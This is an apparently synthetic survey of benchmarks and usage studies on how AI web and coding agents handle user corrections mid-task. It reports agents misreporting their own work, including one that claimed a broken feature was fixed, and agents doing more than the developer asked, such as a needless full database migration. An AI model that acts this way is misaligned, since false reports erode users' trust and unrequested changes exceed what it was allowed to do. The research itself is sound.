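# Benchmarks for correcting web and coding agents during long tasks

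## What these benchmarks test and which task suites they start from

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by clicking through websites, running commands or editing a program's files. In most agent benchmarks, the agent receives a task and works without interruption until it stops. In practice, users often check on the work, notice that something has gone wrong and write a message about it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built benchmarks that include such messages and measure how agents respond to them. Many of these benchmarks reuse tasks from older suites designed for uninterrupted work, along with those suites' websites, code and grading programs.

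### Steps and turns

A web agent works in a loop, which *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes for a suite of website tasks. At each step, the agent has the user's request, a view of the current page and a record of what it has seen and done. It uses these to pick one action, such as clicking a button, typing into a field or going back a page. The site responds, the agent gets a new view, and the loop repeats. A coding agent runs the same loop, but its actions are shell commands and file edits, and its view is the output of those commands.

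In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) ran seven models on 100 long coding tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases. The median run took 33 to 166 steps, depending on the model, and the number of steps had little relation to the score.

Researchers often call such tasks "multi-turn", but the word has two meanings. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) cap each model at 50 turns, where a turn is an exchange between the model and its tools. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "multi-turn" to mean that a simulated user, played by a language model, sends follow-up messages. A step is one action by the agent, a user turn is one message from the user, and an agent can take a hundred steps between two user turns. Because SWE-Bench Pro has no user turns, a high score on it gives little direct information about how a model would respond to a correction.

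### Copies of websites

WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, contains working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and the back office of an online store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. The sites run on the researcher's own machines, and a script resets them to the same starting state, so different agents see the same shop with the same orders. The suite has 812 tasks, each with a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

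Some verifiers check the agent's answer. If the user asks which customer has the most cancellations, the answer has to be exactly "Samantha Jones". Where the wording can vary, a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the expected one, so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count. Other verifiers check the address of the page where the agent finishes. If the user asks to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, the agent has to finish on the GitLab page that lists them. The rest check the state of the site. If the user asks the agent to post a question about whether you need a car in New York, a program checks that the latest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

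None of these example checks depends on the route the agent took, so WebArena can be reused to test corrections. A run that goes wrong, receives a message and ends in the right place passes the same check as a run that never went wrong. The checks can also miss damage along the way. The New York verifier reads only the latest post, so an agent that posted in the wrong forum and then, after a correction, in the right one would pass with the first post still up.

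In 2023 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, and human testers completed 78.24%. *WebATLAS* (2025) treats the human figure as a sign that many of the tasks are impossible, and presents WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks, as the better test. The human figure is weak evidence for that, since Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread requests and incomplete work. Still, a benchmark that alters its tasks needs dependable checks to begin with, and Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) started from WebArena-Lite when they built InterruptBench, which sends agents messages partway through a web task (*When Users Change Their Mind*). Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that scripted checks like WebArena's still reject some correct runs (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*).

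### Repositories and their tests

The coding suites descend from SWE-bench. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with tests. A final filter kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

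The verifier here is a set of the project's own tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the accepted fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must still pass after the agent's changes, so they check whether the agent broke anything else.

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator that misformatted sections headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. For an issue like this, a fail-to-pass test could check that the section is now formatted correctly, and a pass-to-pass test could check that a neighbouring section hasn't changed. The model that Jimenez and colleagues examined found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

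SWE-bench's score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks for which the model's patch passes every test. A partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as the same failure, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. A colleague reading the Sphinx patch could have said in one sentence to check the setting first. SWE-bench gives no such feedback, so its score doesn't show whether the model could have used it.

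Later suites use the same design with different tasks. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination, which means that material from the tasks had leaked into the models' training data. Contamination would be especially harmful in a test of correction, because a model that remembers the accepted fix can produce it regardless of what the user writes.

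OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Deng and colleagues had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements, including the function names the tests use where relevant. This leaves a user little to clarify, though a benchmark designer could withhold some requirements and reveal them later.

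DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has shorter prompts and larger tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 113 tasks across 91 repositories. The tasks were written from scratch, and the verifiers check how the finished program behaves, regardless of how it is implemented. Datacurve reports that the average reference solution is 668 lines. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* makes the comparison of prompts, and also notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. Short prompts suit a test of correction because the agent has to assume more, which leaves more for the user to correct.

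Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that cover command-line work more broadly, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task has an instruction, an isolated environment to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

The best models now pass most of the tasks in these coding suites. In June, R&D World (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Nine months earlier, the best model tested by Deng and colleagues had resolved 43.6% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, reported scores below 65% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* ranks Meta's Muse Wonder first on DeepSWE 1.1, which has the same tasks with revised grading, with an October score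 of 79.0%.

Developers have moved to harder suites. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which requires patches good enough for a real project to accept, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 tasks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives agents up to 20 hours for each. For computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task.

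High scores make the older suites more useful for testing corrections. If a model solves a task when it has the full request but fails when part of the request arrives later, the task's difficulty probably isn't why it failed. But a model that seldom makes mistakes gives a user little to correct, so the designer has to withhold or misstate something at the start, or find harder tasks.

### What the standard protocol fixes

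In the usual protocol, which Wu and colleagues call static, the agent receives the whole request at the start, nobody intervenes while it works, and only the end result counts. Pigott awards partial credit, which makes the grading finer but doesn't change any of this.

WebArena's notation assumes that the user's request stays the same throughout the task. The agent's action at step *t*, written *a*ₜ, depends on the request *i*, the current observation *o*ₜ and the history of earlier actions and observations. The request has no time index, so the notation has no way to represent a message that the user sends partway through the task.

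Fixing the request and the starting state gives every agent the same task and lets one verifier check them all. Deng and colleagues deliberately removed ambiguity to test whether a model can carry out a well-specified repair. But results from fixed tasks don't distinguish failures that are easy to correct from other failures. In the 2023 WebArena tests, GPT-4 had an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, and it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, when a person watching could have told it to continue.

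If a message sent during a task changes the goal, the verifier may check for the wrong result. Zou and colleagues avoid this by splitting an existing task's request into an opening request and a later message. Together, the two mean the same as the original request, so the original verifier still applies.

### Corrections and other messages

Users message an agent during a task for different reasons. In one InterruptBench case, the user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the map's directions page, fills in a starting point and clicks "Go". The user then writes that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh.

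A correction is a message that says or shows that something the agent did or assumed is wrong, such as "That's the wrong starting point, use Randyland." A clarification supplies information the agent lacked without saying that the agent made a mistake. For example, the user might name Randyland before the agent has filled in the form, or in reply to a question. A new requirement adds a demand to the task, such as a request for the bus time as well. Any of these messages is an interruption if it arrives while the agent is still working. A correction sent after the agent has delivered its answer is therefore not an interruption.

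The same distinctions apply to coding tasks. For the Sphinx patch, "check the setting first" is a correction, while "now do the same for the other headings" adds a requirement.

Real messages can be hard to classify. Zou and colleagues sort theirs into additions, revisions and retractions by how they change the content of the request, and they count the Randyland message as an addition. For the agent it works as a correction, because the form already contains the wrong starting point. In the failed run they describe, that starting point stayed in the form and the agent reported times for the wrong route. A message is also hard to classify when a user who typed the wrong place changes it, because the agent's assumption is now wrong even though it followed the user's instructions.

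The kind of message an agent receives affects what a benchmark tests. A correction usually requires the agent to find and undo earlier work, while extra information or an extra demand may only require it to do more. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and an average score over all kinds of message would hide the difference.

### Success, efficiency and effort

Suppose the agent does switch to Randyland. The simplest measure is final success, meaning whether the task ends in the state the user wanted. The base suites' verifiers already check this.

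Two agents can both succeed at a task after very different amounts of work. One might edit the starting point, recompute the route and answer within a few steps, while another might start again from a blank page, repeat the old mistake and need a second message. Correction efficiency is how much a correction improves the result, relative to the number of user turns and the amount of further work by the agent. Zou and colleagues capture part of it by measuring the share of runs that reach the goal within *k* actions after the interruption, for each value of *k*. Measuring the improvement also requires running the same task with and without the intervention, because an agent that would have noticed the wrong starting point unaided gains little from the message.

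User effort is the time, attention and labour that a person spends watching, checking and correcting the agent. Much of it can come before any correction, because someone first has to notice the mistake. A wrong starting point on a map is visible at a glance, but an error in a patch of several hundred lines may take far longer to find. An agent that responds efficiently to corrections can therefore still be tiring to supervise. Wu and colleagues point out that two agents with the same final score can demand very different amounts of effort if one succeeds from a rough request and the other needs a detailed specification and repeated reminders. Their benchmark counts corrective messages, which reflects some of the effort of writing corrections but not the effort of watching the agent. Franzen suggests that engineering teams trying Fable 5.2 measure how often someone has to redirect it.

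## How people correct agents in real use

Designers of correction benchmarks have to decide how often the user steps in, when, and with what kind of message. Records of real work are the best evidence for those choices, and in 2026 researchers published several large collections of such records, most of them about coding.

### Pushback in recorded coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs work with coding agents. Each log contains the user's prompts and the agent's replies, commands and file edits. Entire also links each session to the commits (saved sets of changes to the project) that came out of it, and marks which lines were written by the agent and which by the person. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. The revised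 version, with data up to September, has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 707 repositories.

A turn in SWE-chat is one user prompt plus everything the agent does in response. In the September data, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted 4.5%, so they objected to about half of all turns. The April figures were 39% and 5%. The September rates cover only sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which make up 68.8% of the dataset. These rates hardly vary with how much of the code the agent writes, from none of it to all of it.

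Users object about ten times as often after the agent has finished as while it is working. Short turns probably explain part of this, since the median turn lasts about 20 seconds and only one in a thousand runs for 55 minutes or more. Users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to execution. The command that ends Claude Code's planning mode is the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but makes up only 0.1% of all actions.

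Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into three categories. In a failure report, the user says something doesn't work. In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it still broken. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to change. In a correction, the user supplies the fix or a new direction, for example by pointing out a data field the agent had overlooked.

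That last category is wider than the usual meaning of "correction". The instructions to the labelling model include "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example, although the agent has made no mistake and the user has only changed the requirements. The 45.7% therefore includes an unknown share of cases where the user changed their mind. A newer scheme in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has separate labels for a user who says the agent got something wrong and a user who changes the approach because of what the agent did.

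Definitions can greatly change the measured rate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat's early data, and found only about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns in command-line sessions. They counted each breakdown once, however many messages the developer wrote about it, and a second check removed 46% of the candidates their language model had proposed. A simulated user would object to every second response if based on SWE-chat's rate, but to every twentieth if based on Tang and colleagues' rate.

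### Users, questions and discarded code

Baumann and colleagues also give each session one of three personas, or a fourth label if none fits. An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. A vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and a mind changer revises the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers are the most common. In the April data, they accounted for 47% of sessions even among those in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code. Mind changers accounted for 5% of those sessions and 10% of the others.

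Agents seldom avoid a correction by asking first. In the September data, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how the user and the agent shared the coding. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two sources cover different groups of users and may count clarifications differently. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to the agent's built-in question tool, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply may not count.

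Users sometimes correct an agent by deleting its code instead of sending a message. In the September data, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits, up from 44.3% in April. These percentages are of all lines agents wrote, including those the agent itself later replaced. In April, agents had replaced 9.3% of their own lines, typically after pushback, while people had deleted 42.2%. Users therefore removed much of the unwanted code themselves, which a benchmark that only sends messages leaves out. The rise in surviving lines since April is hard to interpret because the mix of agents and projects changed along with the models.

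People also correct agents' work outside programming. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals, including architects and video producers, as they worked with AI agents. The professionals used 65.9% of the agents' outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. They often made these corrections in other software, where the agent couldn't see them. One architect took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt part of it in a design program.

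### What SWE-chat leaves out

The developers recorded in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions, which makes them early adopters. The dataset contains no private company code, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. A session is included only if the user commits something, so users who give up and discard everything leave no record. The hardest cases for correction are therefore probably the most likely to be missing.

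The pushback labels are another weak point because they came from a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. On 100 prompts that two people had labelled, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback and 67% of the time on the exact category. The two people had separately labelled 90 of those prompts and agreed with each other 94.4% and 88.9% of the time, respectively. Baumann and colleagues chose this model over a more accurate one because of the cost, and they warn against taking the labels at face value. The pushback figure is therefore only precise enough to support a rough estimate of about "nearly half of turns".

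### Which mistakes people correct

Tang and colleagues looked at what went wrong in 16,118 breakdowns from SWE-chat and from chat histories that other developers had published, which include work in code editors and on the command line. The table gives the share of breakdowns that took each form, and one breakdown can take several.

| Form of breakdown | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
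| Breaks an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreads what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Runs malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code, the failure that SWE-bench's tests are best at catching, ranks only fourth among the failures. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Such a migration could pass every test and the developer could still correct it. The differences between editor and command line don't show that the interface matters, because the agents and tasks differ too.

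*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their work with coding agents and found similar causes. The respondents stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49% of visible resolutions came only after the developer had pushed back. The method accounts for much of this figure, because a breakdown entered the data only if the developer objected to it. A mistake that the agent noticed and repaired in time would usually not appear, so the figure isn't strong evidence that agents don't fix their own mistakes. Only 9.33% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution, so in most cases the log doesn't show whether the correction worked.

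Some corrections fail. In one SWE-chat session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user had corrected it more than once.

### Interruptions and approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic has data from far more sessions than any outside researcher, though only from its own products. In its February figures, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which Claude Code never asked for approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and watch for problems instead. They may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

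A user's approval is weak evidence that they examined the action closely. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A simulated user who examines every action and objects to each bad one would be more attentive than many real users.

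Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The largest category, at 32%, covers users supplying either missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Many interruptions are therefore not corrections, and some end the agent's part of the work.

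The result also depends on who corrects the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four user turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, 4% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, compared with 15% of experts' sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%.

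Part of that gap may exist because the rating was based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Even so, the same agent could look good or bad at taking correction depending on how much the simulated user knows.

### Taking over from a web agent

On the web, people often correct an agent by doing the next step themselves. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent built on GPT-4o. Half of the tasks came from an existing benchmark, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over the browser at any time.

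This produced 400 recorded runs. It is unclear how much of the work people did, because the paper counts 1,476 human steps out of 4,224, or 35%, but its averages per task imply about 16%. By those averages, the person acted for about 24 seconds per benchmark task and the agent for 93.

Participants stepped in for three kinds of reasons. Some interventions corrected errors, such as a wrong click or a loop of useless actions. Others expressed preferences, which the original request had often left out. For example, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was choosing. The rest helped the agent past obstacles such as captchas and awkward menus, or stopped it before it could do something irreversible.

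Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they acted and whether they gave control back. Hands-off users almost never intervened. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent, while collaborative users made short, early interventions and consistently handed control back. The researchers set the clustering method to return four groups, and with only 20 participants the boundaries between the groups are uncertain. Whether users give control back still matters for a benchmark, because an agent can only show that it has understood a correction if it gets to continue.

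Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict. The best model, a tuned version of Google's Gemma 27B, predicted correctly at 85.3% of the 251 test steps. Always predicting "no intervention" gives the same score, because people intervened at 37 of those steps. The tuned model caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Untuned commercial models caught more interventions in some settings but raised many more false alarms.

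The commercial models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, but newer ones still do poorly on a related task. When Hayati and colleagues asked models to predict whether a professional would use, modify or reject an agent's output, GPT-6 reached an F1 score of 51.3%, where 100% would mean no misses and no false alarms. A language model told to act like a user may therefore not step in when a real user would.

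### Requirements for a realistic test

These records give a benchmark designer several targets:

- Most objections should come after the agent has stopped, and only some during its work. In SWE-chat the ratio is about ten to one.
- The user should volunteer corrections, since Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of SWE-chat's turns.
- Tasks should contain explicit constraints that the usual tests don't check, because broken constraints figure in 38.3% of Tang and colleagues' breakdowns.
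- Changed requirements need a label of their own. They account for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data.
- The same user should be able to behave differently from one session to the next. In SWE-chat, a user's most frequent persona fits 74.5% of that user's sessions on average.
- A simulated web user should let most steps pass and sometimes act directly. Even without the hands-off group, people intervened at only 37 of Guo and colleagues' 251 test steps.

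## Interrupting a web task partway through

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues released in April 2026, tests a simple form of intervention in which a language model writes every user message in advance. The simulated user therefore doesn't watch the run or react to it. This differs from real use, but it lets the researchers compare the same task with and without the message.

### Splitting the request

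Zou and colleagues started from the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task's request as an opening request and a later message, in three versions:

- In an addition, the opening request lacks a detail and the message supplies it.
- In a revision, the opening request contains a wrong detail and the message corrects it.
- In a retraction, the opening request contains an extra condition and the message withdraws it.

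The Randyland message is an addition, because the opening request gives no starting point. If the task tested revision instead, the opening request might name the wrong museum. If it tested retraction, the user might ask for a route with an extra stop and then drop the stop.

Each split had to meet three constraints. The two parts together had to mean the same as the original request. Leaving out the message had to change the correct answer. The message also had to sound like something a user would write. The researchers reviewed all the splits by hand.

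### Replaying the run

The test itself has three steps:

1. The agent receives only the opening request and works until it stops. The researchers save this run and count its actions.
2. They replay the saved actions up to 60% of the run's length. For a run of 20 actions, the replay stops after the twelfth.
3. They insert the message, and the agent continues from the page it has reached.

In the Randyland run, the agent had requested a route from downtown Pittsburgh before the interruption. To succeed, it had to change the starting point and recompute the routes before reporting the difference.

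The saved run from step 1 is also the baseline. The verifier checks it against the full request, even though the agent never saw the message in that run. Each task therefore has one result with the message and one without it.

### Success within *k* actions

Zou and colleagues report SR(*k*), the share of runs that succeed within *k* actions after the message:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*]

Here *N* is the number of runs, and τᵢ is the number of actions run *i* needs to succeed after the message. The term 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*] is 1 if run *i* succeeds within *k* actions and 0 otherwise. For example, if one run succeeds after 4 actions, another after 12, and two never succeed, SR(10) is 25% and SR(20) is 50%.

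On additions, Opus 4.5's success rate was about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. The other five models also made most of their gains within about 10 actions, so a run that hasn't succeeded by then seldom succeeds later.

SR(*k*) measures speed only by the number of actions. Unlike turn-discounted scores, it doesn't fall when the user has to send more messages, and it doesn't count how much the model writes before each action. On additions, Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost exactly as many actions with the message as without it, but it produced about 1,700 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

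### Tasks gained and lost

For each pair of runs, both can succeed, both can fail, or only one can succeed. A task counts as gained if only the run with the message succeeds, and as lost if only the baseline succeeds.

On additions, Opus 4.5 completed 21 of the 165 tasks both with and without the message, and failed 73 both ways. It completed another 70 only with the message and 1 only without it. Its successes rose from 22 (21 + 1) without the message to 91 (21 + 70) with it, or from 13% to 55%. The table shows the same calculation for all six models.

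| Model | Succeeds without message | Succeeds with message | Gained | Lost | Share of baseline successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 70 | 1 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 55 | 4 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 52 | 3 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 35 | 5 | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 32 | 2 | 14% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 36 | 27 | 5 | 36% |

An agent can only lose a task to a message if it would otherwise have solved it, so losses are better measured against the tasks it solves without the message than against all tasks. Zou and colleagues call losses rare because each model lost at most 5 of all 165 tasks, but Mistral-Large-3 solved 14 tasks without the message and lost 5 of them. On retractions, it lost 10 of the 21 tasks it had solved without the message, while Opus 4.5 lost 6 of 50.

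These percentages come from few tasks, and chance may explain some of the losses. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi K2.6 repeatedly on a sample of desktop tasks with user messages. It solved 27.0% of them in a single attempt and 38.8% at least once in six attempts. An agent this inconsistent would fail some previously solved tasks on a second run even if nobody sent it a message. Measuring the harm from the message itself would require resuming each run at the 60% point several times without the message.

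Token use and action counts also differ between the groups. When both runs failed, the run with the message usually used more tokens, about 350 more for Opus 4.5 and 2,600 more for Haiku 4.5. On tasks gained with the message, five of the six models took fewer actions than in the baseline. The paper's text lists Haiku 4.5 as needing 6.67 extra actions on these tasks, but its table gives that figure for the three lost tasks and shows 2.31 fewer actions for the gained ones.

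### Information and correction

The rise from 22 to 91 tasks shows that the message helped, but the necessity constraint nearly guarantees this, because without the message the agent doesn't know that the trip starts at Randyland. An agent that learned this before it opened the map would also do better than the baseline, without having to correct anything. The increase therefore reflects both the value of the information and the agent's ability to repair what it has already done.

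A third run, in which the agent has the full request from the start, would show how much receiving a detail late lowers its success rate. The drop would be about 5 percentage points if Opus 4.5 solved 60% of the tasks that way, and about 25 points if it solved 80%. Zou and colleagues compare only runs that begin with the altered request, so their results fit either case.

Another weakness of the baseline is that an agent can sometimes succeed without the user's message. Opus 4.5 did so on 22 additions, 4 revisions and 50 retractions. It may have guessed some of the missing details, or ignored extra conditions that the user was about to drop. On retractions, the message raised its successes only from 50 to 85.

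Revisions come closest to a correction. Opus 4.5 went from 4 successes to 89 on them, so it was clearly able to use a corrected detail. But the user had made the mistake, and the agent had followed its instructions. In additions the user left something out, and in retractions the user asked for too much. The user never responds to an error by the agent, such as a broken constraint or a misread request, although those were the most common breakdowns Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions. Because the researchers wrote the messages before the run, the user can't object to anything the agent did during it.

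The repairs are also small. Zou and colleagues describe the messages as "informational" and say that they don't invalidate progress already made. The Randyland task is a partial exception, because the agent had to discard a computed route, but it only had to edit one field and search again. The benchmark doesn't require an agent to deal with an action it can't undo, such as making a payment or sending an email.

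A further experiment used opening requests with several faults and up to three messages of mixed kinds. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message added required information, so the increase is weak evidence of how well the model tolerates interruptions. After three messages the agent had the full request, as it did after the single message in the main test, but there it succeeded on 52% to 55% of tasks. Combining several changes may be harder than handling one, although the opening requests in these tasks were also further from the correct ones.

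Zou and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3.1 as a case of later updates interfering with earlier ones. Its success rate fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three, a difference of one task.

### When the message arrives

A late message can be harder to handle than an early one because the agent has done more work on the old assumption. Zou and colleagues inserted messages 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through a run, and concluded that large models do better with late messages, while smaller models do better with early ones.

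The data on how the timing of the message affects scores are doubtful. In the results table, Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical scores at the 40%, 60% and 80% points of the task, even on each individual website. Haiku 4.5's 27.9% at the 60% point also conflicts with its 38.2% in the main test. Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3 also have identical scores at 80%. Among the models without duplicated rows, Opus 4.5 improved from 47% with the earliest message to 57% with the latest, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Two models are too few to support a general claim about model size.

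A message sent at a fixed percentage also reaches different agents at different stages of the task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends each message when the agent reaches a milestone. In a flight search, for example, the user might ask for nonstop flights only, after the agent has seen the first results.

On average, the first milestone came at 56.8% of the length of a run on the opening request alone, close to the 60% in InterruptBench, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. For half of the tasks, the earliest and latest agents to reach the same milestone were at least 36 percentage points apart. At the 60% mark, one agent might be choosing a flight while another is still filling in the search form.

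Sending the message at a milestone has its own problem, because a language model has to judge when the agent has reached it. If the agent never reaches the milestone, it never receives the message, and Zhang and colleagues count the undelivered requirements as failures. Their scores therefore also depend on how well agents handle the work before the message.

### Results with newer models

All six models in InterruptBench date from 2025, and several now have successors. DynaRev, from October 2026, includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Its 181 tasks come from the existing suites Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web 2. Each task has about seven requirements, spread over an average of 3.2 user messages, including the opening request.

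A user's message can add a requirement, replace one, or make one depend on what the agent finds. For example, the user might accept an overnight flight only if daytime flights cost over $150 more. In one such case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option was now acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met every requirement on 43.1% of tasks, the highest share, and Opus 5.5 did so on 36.5%. These results can't be compared with InterruptBench's because the tasks are harder and the grading is stricter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also helped build the tasks, judged the milestones and graded the results, which may have favoured it.

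Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison that InterruptBench lacks, giving each model 30 tasks both with the full request at the start and with requirements added along the way. Across all model-task pairs, the score improved with gradual delivery in 32% of cases, worsened in 28% and stayed the same in 40%. Opus 5.5 met fewer requirements with gradual delivery, by 11 points on one group of 15 tasks and 17 points on the other, and took 11 to 14 more steps. GPT-6.1 Sol met more, by 8 and 12 points. Gradual delivery can guide an agent through useful intermediate stages, but it can also cause repeated work. With 15 tasks in each group, the differences between models are uncertain.

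In a separate check, a language model judged the agents' actions right after each message and rated them appropriate for 67% to 69% of messages, with little difference between models. Opus 5.5 met an average of 67.7% of a message's requirements at the end when its initial response was appropriate, and 62.8% when it was not. An appropriate initial response is therefore weak evidence that the agent will carry out the change.

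Zhang and colleagues also tested what an agent should do with its earlier work when a message arrives. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a limit of 100 steps.

| What happens when a message arrives | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues as before | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Instructions merged into one request | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| History cleared | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| History cleared, instructions merged | 66.3% | 52.8 |
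| History cleared, browser reset | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| History cleared, browser reset, instructions merged | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Merging all the instructions into one up-to-date request and continuing from the current page worked best. Resetting the browser discarded useful progress, and some runs then used up their steps redoing that work. A reset might help more when the agent has already damaged something, which wasn't necessarily the case in these tasks.

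Wang and colleagues built 152 interactive tasks in desktop programs such as the 3D tool Blender. The agent receives messages after a set number of steps, when it asks a question, or when it declares the work finished. The last trigger matches real coding sessions better than InterruptBench does, because users in those sessions mostly object after the agent has stopped.

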